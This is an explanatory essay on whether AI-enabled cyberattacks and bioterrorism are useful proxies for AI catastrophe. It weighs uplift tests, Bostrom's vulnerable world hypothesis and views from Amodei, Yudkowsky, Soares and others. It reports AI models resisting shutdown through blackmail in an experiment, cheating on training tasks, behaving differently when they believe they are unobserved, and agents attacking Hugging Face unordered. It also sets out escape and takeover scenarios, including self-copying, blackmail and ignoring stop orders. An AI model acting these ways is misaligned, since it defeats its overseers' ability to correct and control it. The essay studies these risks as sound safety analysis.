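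Developers try to avoid this by training models to be harmless as well as helpful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that users keep finding ways around such training, and that anyone who can retrain a model can undo the training cheaply. Developers can also use the same training methods to give a model harmful goals, perhaps because a government forces them to. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that one of their training methods could make it easier to create harmful systems.

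An AGI whose goals included resisting misuse might be very good at it. But safety researchers often want AI systems to accept correction from people, and a system that does may also accept a new and harmful goal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the tradeoff is unavoidable, partly because it depends on whose goals the system serves. An AGI that gave weight to the interests of everyone it could affect would not help one group dominate the rest. But this would not stop somebody from retraining the system to serve a smaller group.

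Another reason is that alignment comes in different kinds and degrees. An agent with the fixed goal of keeping the lights on might ignore a hostile new manager who ordered a blackout, while an agent that always adopted its current manager's goals would obey. A fixed goal makes misuse harder, but it is dangerous if the designers got it wrong, because they may be unable to correct it. A system might also be aligned well enough not to take over, but not precisely enough to carry out every plan a user might have.

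They also recommend methods that may avoid the tradeoff. Robustness researchers work on keeping a model's behaviour the same when somebody tries to trick it. AI control uses monitoring and restrictions that are meant to work even if the model is untrustworthy. Governments could slow a race between companies or require outside assessments before release, and either policy could plausibly reduce both dangers. Releasing a powerful model's weights gives more people the chance to misuse the model, but it also helps independent safety researchers and may prevent a few companies from gaining too much power.

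OpenAI's results for Astra are some evidence that a developer can reduce both dangers at once, because the model refused more harmful requests and was better at staying within its assigned task. But the tests were OpenAI's own, and they covered misuse by customers. They could not show what would happen if a thief retrained the model, or if the people in charge of it wanted to misuse it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that researchers should give up on alignment. Alignment could be worth pursuing even if it always increased misuse, as long as it reduced the danger of a takeover by more, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

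## Are cyberwar and bioterrorism good near-term proxies for AI catastrophe?

Most company thresholds measure how much a model could help a hacker or a bioterrorist. Anyone who uses those results as a guide to AI catastrophe in general is treating cyberwar and bioterrorism as proxies, and could be making any of four claims:

- timing: AI-enabled attacks will happen before an unintended catastrophe does;
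- measurement: researchers can measure the danger of such attacks now, and the results also show how close the other dangers are;
- means: an unintended catastrophe would do its damage in the same ways, so protection against attackers would help against it too;
- warning: a small attack would prompt people to act against larger dangers.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. The timing claim would be right but the warning claim wrong if, for instance, hackers used AI against power companies for years before anything worse happened, and governments responded only by buying better security software.

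### Why harm doesn't need superintelligence

The case for concentrating on attacks starts from the fact that an AI system can be dangerous without being very clever. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023. He doubted that large language models would lead to AGI, and was more worried about what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable, widely used systems that can act in the outside world. He thought access mattered more than intelligence, since a fool with nuclear launch codes could destroy more than a genius without them. He feared that terrorists with AI might start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than COVID-19. He didn't claim to know how likely this was, only that the chance was above zero.

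Marcus also called current models a "dress rehearsal" for later systems that might be harder to control, but he didn't offer terrorism as a measure of extinction risk. That June he told Agence France-Presse that he wasn't very concerned about extinction for the time being because the scenarios weren't concrete enough (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He also saw little point in ranking dangers, writing that doctors should still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

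In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

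In Bostrom's thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics or try to confiscate all the glass, but other people would work out the secret and some glass would remain. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, even if only out of curiosity. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that this is so.

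Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

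Giving more people the ability to carry out a devastating attack can greatly raise the risk of one, even if nobody becomes more willing to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out such an attack in any given year if they knew how. If 1,000 people know how, the chance of an attack is about 0.1 percent a year. If AI gives a million people the same ability, the chance rises to 63 percent.

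The calculation assumes that everyone who wants to attack and can do so will. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei considers the best objection to his fears about bioterrorism to be that some of these people may not. A disturbed person might lack the patience for months of work, worry about catching the disease, or prefer a more military kind of violence. But he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this, because ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been willing to prepare for a long time.

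Bostrom counts an event as devastation only if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. To kill that many people, a pandemic would have to be about 80 times as deadly as COVID-19 was in its first two years. GovAI's week-long blackout would fall short by a factor of more than 80,000. The most closely studied cyberattacks are therefore what Bostrom calls grey balls, which are harmful but not devastating, while a contagious engineered pathogen might be a black ball.

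The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that very unlikely, extreme cases make a poor basis for policy.

Data on cyber extortion over time now exist, but they answer only part of his objection. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, while the number of active groups rose from 33 to 114, according to *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a summary of a *Financial Times* analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Incidents per group rose only from about 45 to 62, so most of the growth came from new groups. The figures don't show how much damage each attack did. The growth also began before AI tools were common, and none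 of the incidents the company analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage both in biology and against critical infrastructure. They therefore want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, much as they restrict access to uranium, by tracking advanced AI chips and protecting model weights from theft.

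But they treat rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as three separate threats, rather than using terrorism as a proxy for everything else. In their view, AI worsens the existing threat of terrorism, whereas loss of control would open new routes to mass destruction. They call loss of control the least understood of the three.

### Which danger comes first?

Some people who defend infrastructure support the timing claim. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, expects cyberattacks on operational technology to kill people. He thinks hackers could feed their knowledge from years of operations into AI models to attack on a larger scale, Adevărul reports. Lee agrees with Amodei's warning that people will die, but he is thinking of human attackers. He says that talk of AI acting entirely by itself can distract from the attacks already under way.

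In January 2026, Amodei ranked the dangers by severity. Of the ways individuals and small groups might use AI for destruction, biology worried him by far the most. He gave cyberattacks less attention because they are much less likely to kill as many people and because defenders have some hope of keeping up. He thought people should probably worry substantially more about a third kind of misuse, in which a government or company uses AI to seize power. Tests of hacking and virology don't measure that danger either.

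In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had shown that the risk to cybersecurity was real, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might not be far behind. If he is right about both this order and how deadly each risk is, cyberattacks come before biological ones but are less deadly, so they are a poor guide to how bad the later dangers will be.

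By September it looked less clear that cyberwar and bioterrorism would come before an unintended AI catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his two reasons were AI's growing ability to develop more advanced AI and the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered.

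TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he feared a swarm of similarly misaligned agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within six to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026). That would be more than the damage from GovAI's blackout, and it could happen as early as March 2027.

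This forecast covers only what agents could do, and the July agents were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Amodei also acknowledges that critics accuse him of hype and of seeking regulations that suit his company. Still, agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone is known to have used AI in a biological attack or to black out a city. The timing claim is probably right that small attacks will come before large catastrophes, but it is less reliable in placing bioterrorism before misaligned agents.

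The record of attacks is also incomplete. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop the WannaCry malware in 2017, points out that criminals rarely pay for advanced methods when they can trick someone into giving them a password. Countries such as China, Russia and the United States build advanced tools but hold them in reserve, so outsiders see only the tools these countries use.

### What tests of attackers' uplift can measure

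The claim that these risks can be measured is strongest for cyberattacks. AISI can run a model through a complete simulated attack and count the steps it finishes. In biology, even a randomised trial with 153 people couldn't rule out that AI had doubled a novice's chance of success. It is harder to tell whether either kind of result is also a guide to loss of control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the decisive danger is a system nobody can correct. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare building such a system to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they can't go and repair it after launch. Developers can likewise test and retrain an AI system while it is too weak to resist. The first system strong enough to resist has to be safe already, and developers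 can't fully reproduce its situation in tests on weaker systems.

A model scores high on an uplift test by doing what its user asks, so the test doesn't measure whether the model will stop when told to. Suppose one model completes 90 percent of a set of hacking tasks and always stops when told to, while another completes 40 percent but ignores one in ten orders to stop. An uplift test would rank the first model as more dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Soares would worry more about the second.

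One reply is that an AI system has to be capable before it can escape human control. A model that can't hack is unlikely to break out of a well-protected computer, even if it tries. Low scores on a hacking test are therefore reassuring about loss of control as well, though high scores don't show whether a model would try to escape.

But a low score is reassuring only if the model did its best, since a model that hid its abilities would also score low. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's evaluations. When researchers altered the internal workings of another model to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse. The reply is therefore weakest for the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

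Researchers can also test for misalignment directly. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Critics say such tests entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers recognise only afterwards. He describes an experiment that used Anthropic's real training tasks, some of which made cheating possible. Claude cheated despite being told not to, then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The wider misbehaviour went away when researchers instead told Claude that cheating was allowed because it would help them find flaws in the tasks. These results would have been hard to predict from a test of hacking skill.

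Amodei rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable, or even that theory alone shows it to be probable. He thinks models pick up many human-like motives from their training text and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei caricatures people more worried than he is. Even so, Amodei's June proposal would require independent testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. He wouldn't need separate tests for loss of control and automated research if the cybersecurity and biological weapons tests were adequate proxies for them.

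Hendrycks and colleagues explain why the last area is hard to test. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person, designing the next generation of AI with no human involved. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Developers can't safely rehearse the later stages, because a failed rehearsal could cause a loss of control.

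Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of accidentally igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a government in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control, which is over 33,000 times Compton's limit.

Ordinary testing can't come close to that limit. If n independent trials produce no failures, a rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Developers would need a million clean trials to show that the rate was below three in a million, and the result would hold only for situations like those in the trials. Even if all 122 of AISI's runs in July had been clean, they would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below about 2.5 percent.

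### Would an uncontrolled AI do damage in the same ways?

Descriptions of loss of control often include hacking and pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped agent that copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money as North Korean hackers do, and blackmails its opponents. It then takes over robots to release biological weapons. In Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional scenario, an escaped AI also causes a pandemic. Nairametrics reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, warned of systems that could "hack anything" and gain real power and resources.

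If these descriptions are roughly right, defences such as separate networks and DNA screening would help against both human attackers and misaligned AI. A water company, for example, could take its controllers off the internet without first settling the debate about misalignment. This makes the means claim the most useful of the four in practice.

The overlap isn't complete, though. The threat of retaliation may restrain a hostile government, but an escaped agent has no territory to bomb and may not care about being attacked. A misaligned agent also may not need to break in if its owner has already given it access.

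Some attacks would fall between misuse and accident. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that his reasonable worst case is an accidental, runaway attack involving AI, like a much more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya. He pictures hospitals turning ambulances away, schools unable to pay their bills and shops unable to take payments. Somebody would have launched the attack on purpose without wanting it to go so far, so it would be an example of AI catastrophe more than a proxy for one.

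People concerned with structural risk object, more basically, that people learn from attacks to look for a culprit. When hackers shut off a town's water, investigators can try to find out who did it. They would have much less to look for in a case of gradual disempowerment, or in the similar process that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which switching AI off eventually becomes too disruptive for anyone to accept. A count of attacks would include none of the decisions that led to these outcomes.

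Efforts to defend against AI-enabled attacks may already have caused unintended disruption in 2026, though less serious than a catastrophe. AI has been finding software flaws faster, so organisations have been installing fixes faster. According to Adevărul, American officials linked the rush of updates to several outages, which affected Microsoft services, US air traffic and an internal network at the National Security Agency. If the officials are right, a count of AI-enabled attacks would miss this disruption because no attacker planned it.

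Bostrom's hypothesis partly meets this objection, because it doesn't require a malicious actor. Besides technology that lets a small group kill millions, he considers weapons that favour whoever strikes first, which could drive cautious governments into war. He also considers a profitable process that harms the whole world and is hard to regulate, and an invention whose danger nobody notices in time. Bioterrorism is a good example of a small group gaining the power to kill millions, but we can learn little from it about the other vulnerabilities.

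Attacks can also expose structural weaknesses. The July intrusions in Minnesota showed that many small towns had unintentionally left the same kind of equipment poorly protected. But hackers expose only the weaknesses they exploit. If a utility has gradually lost the engineers who can run it by hand, people may not find out until the automatic controls fail.

### Would a small disaster lead to the right response?

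Two events in the summer of 2026 provided a rough test of the warning claim. Hackers attacked American water systems, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, within about two weeks of each other. American officials offered utilities advice and free security help after the water attacks, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Nairametrics reports that Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

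In both cases the response fitted the cause people saw, though two cases can't establish a rule. The water attacks led to better protection for water systems, and the attack that no one ordered led to more concern about misalignment. A larger AI-enabled attack by Iran might therefore do little to prepare anyone for a loss of control, unless investigators found that the AI had done something its users didn't want.

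An AI capability can serve as a warning without causing a disaster. Amodei wrote in June that policymakers had become more open to regulation partly because of what Mythos Preview could do, and the model hadn't attacked anyone's infrastructure. He also thought the first government measures were at least a year behind the technology.

His approach to regulation depends on warnings arriving in time. For several years he argued that laws should mainly make companies disclose their tests and incidents, and that stricter rules should wait for clearer evidence. In June 2026 he decided that the evidence was clear enough and called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But he still wanted to hold off on harsher measures, of the kind suited to nuclear material, until the danger required them. Waiting makes sense if smaller catastrophes come before larger ones. Yudkowsky and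 Soares would answer that the first clear sign that a system can't be corrected may come too late for anyone to act on it.

Fear can also produce a bad response. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version of his story, governments act after bombs have destroyed a few cities, and they do so with constant surveillance and summary executions. A country that suffers an AI-enabled cyberattack might decide that it needs more powerful AI than its enemies, and so speed up the race that makes a loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to go further and sabotage rivals' AI projects, sometimes with cyberattacks, if those projects seem close to giving one country dominance.

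Sceptics of AI catastrophe think the search for warnings is already distorting priorities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims. They would therefore put most defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and better-protected software. They also oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, since a failure at any one of them would then affect everybody.

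Their advice suits a water utility, because taking a controller offline works against any hacker, whatever model they use. It is less convincing for a contagious pathogen because, as Amodei points out, health services would have to organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people quickly. The Hugging Face attack also counts against their argument about slow change. The agents were inside an AI company, running on a model it had not released, so slow adoption of AI by other organisations made no difference.

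Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with Marcus. They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it, and would control such systems with limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. People can accept all of this without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that debates about whether chatbots might help somebody build a biological or nuclear weapon have drawn attention away from what armed forces already do with AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. They cite Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. They also warn that personal data in commercial models could help armies pick out individuals, and that the models' flaws give enemies new ways to attack. They want military systems kept separate from commercial models.

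This is a fair criticism of company thresholds, which mostly cover what terrorists and criminals might do with a model, not what a paying government might do. It is harder to show that concern about bioweapons caused the neglect, since governments had their own reasons not to discuss how they choose targets. Lee makes almost the opposite complaint, that talk of uncontrolled AI distracts from human attackers. Marcus would tell both to stop arguing over which risk deserves attention. That works for public debate, but less well for a small utility whose only technician has one free afternoon a week and has to choose which risk to work on.

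### A regional water outage

Suppose hackers use an AI system to attack 60 water utilities in one American region, leaving about 400,000 people without safe tap water for three days. Investigators recover the hackers' records and confirm that AI wrote most of the scripts. This would be much worse than the July attacks, and nobody has shown that AI played a part in those.

| Claim | What the outage would tell us | What we still wouldn't know about loss of control |
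|---|---|---|
| Timing | An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure did serious public harm before any AI system permanently escaped human control | Whether a loss of control was months or decades away |
| Measurement | How many utilities the hackers reached, and how fast | Whether the AI would have stopped if somebody had told it to |
| Means | Which controllers were exposed, and which plants could run by hand | Whether people could remove an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere |
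| Warning | How governments respond when they have a human enemy to blame | Whether they would respond as strongly with no enemy to blame |

Even the uplift from AI would be hard to measure. Suppose the hackers tried 1,000 utilities and got into 60. Without AI, they might have had time to try only 100 and got into six. AI would then have multiplied the damage by ten without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. But investigators would have to guess what the hackers could have done without AI, because nobody could rerun the attack.

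How much the outage should change anyone's mind about loss of control depends on how the AI behaved. Someone might believe the next generation of agents has a 10 percent chance of resisting being stopped. An attack in which the AI only followed the hackers' instructions would be about as likely whether or not those agents will resist, so the estimate should stay near 10 percent. It might rise slightly, because the developer presumably trained the AI to refuse such requests and the training failed.

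Now suppose the records show that the hackers chose one utility, and that the agent went on to attack 59 others and ignored an order to stop. Say that this has a 10 percent chance of happening if the next generation will resist being stopped, and a 1 percent chance if it won't. The new estimate would be

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.53

The belief should rise from 10 percent to about 53 percent, even though 400,000 people lost their water for three days in both cases. The numbers are invented, but they show why investigators would need the agent's instructions and a record of what it did after the order to stop, as well as a count of the people affected.

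The outage could also happen without hackers, if a company that runs all 60 utilities had put them under one AI agent and the agent shut down pumps to finish a maintenance job early. If staff noticed and switched the agent off within an hour, that would be good evidence that people could still control it. But if the company had already laid off the people who knew how to run the pumps by hand, switching off the agent wouldn't restore the water supply.
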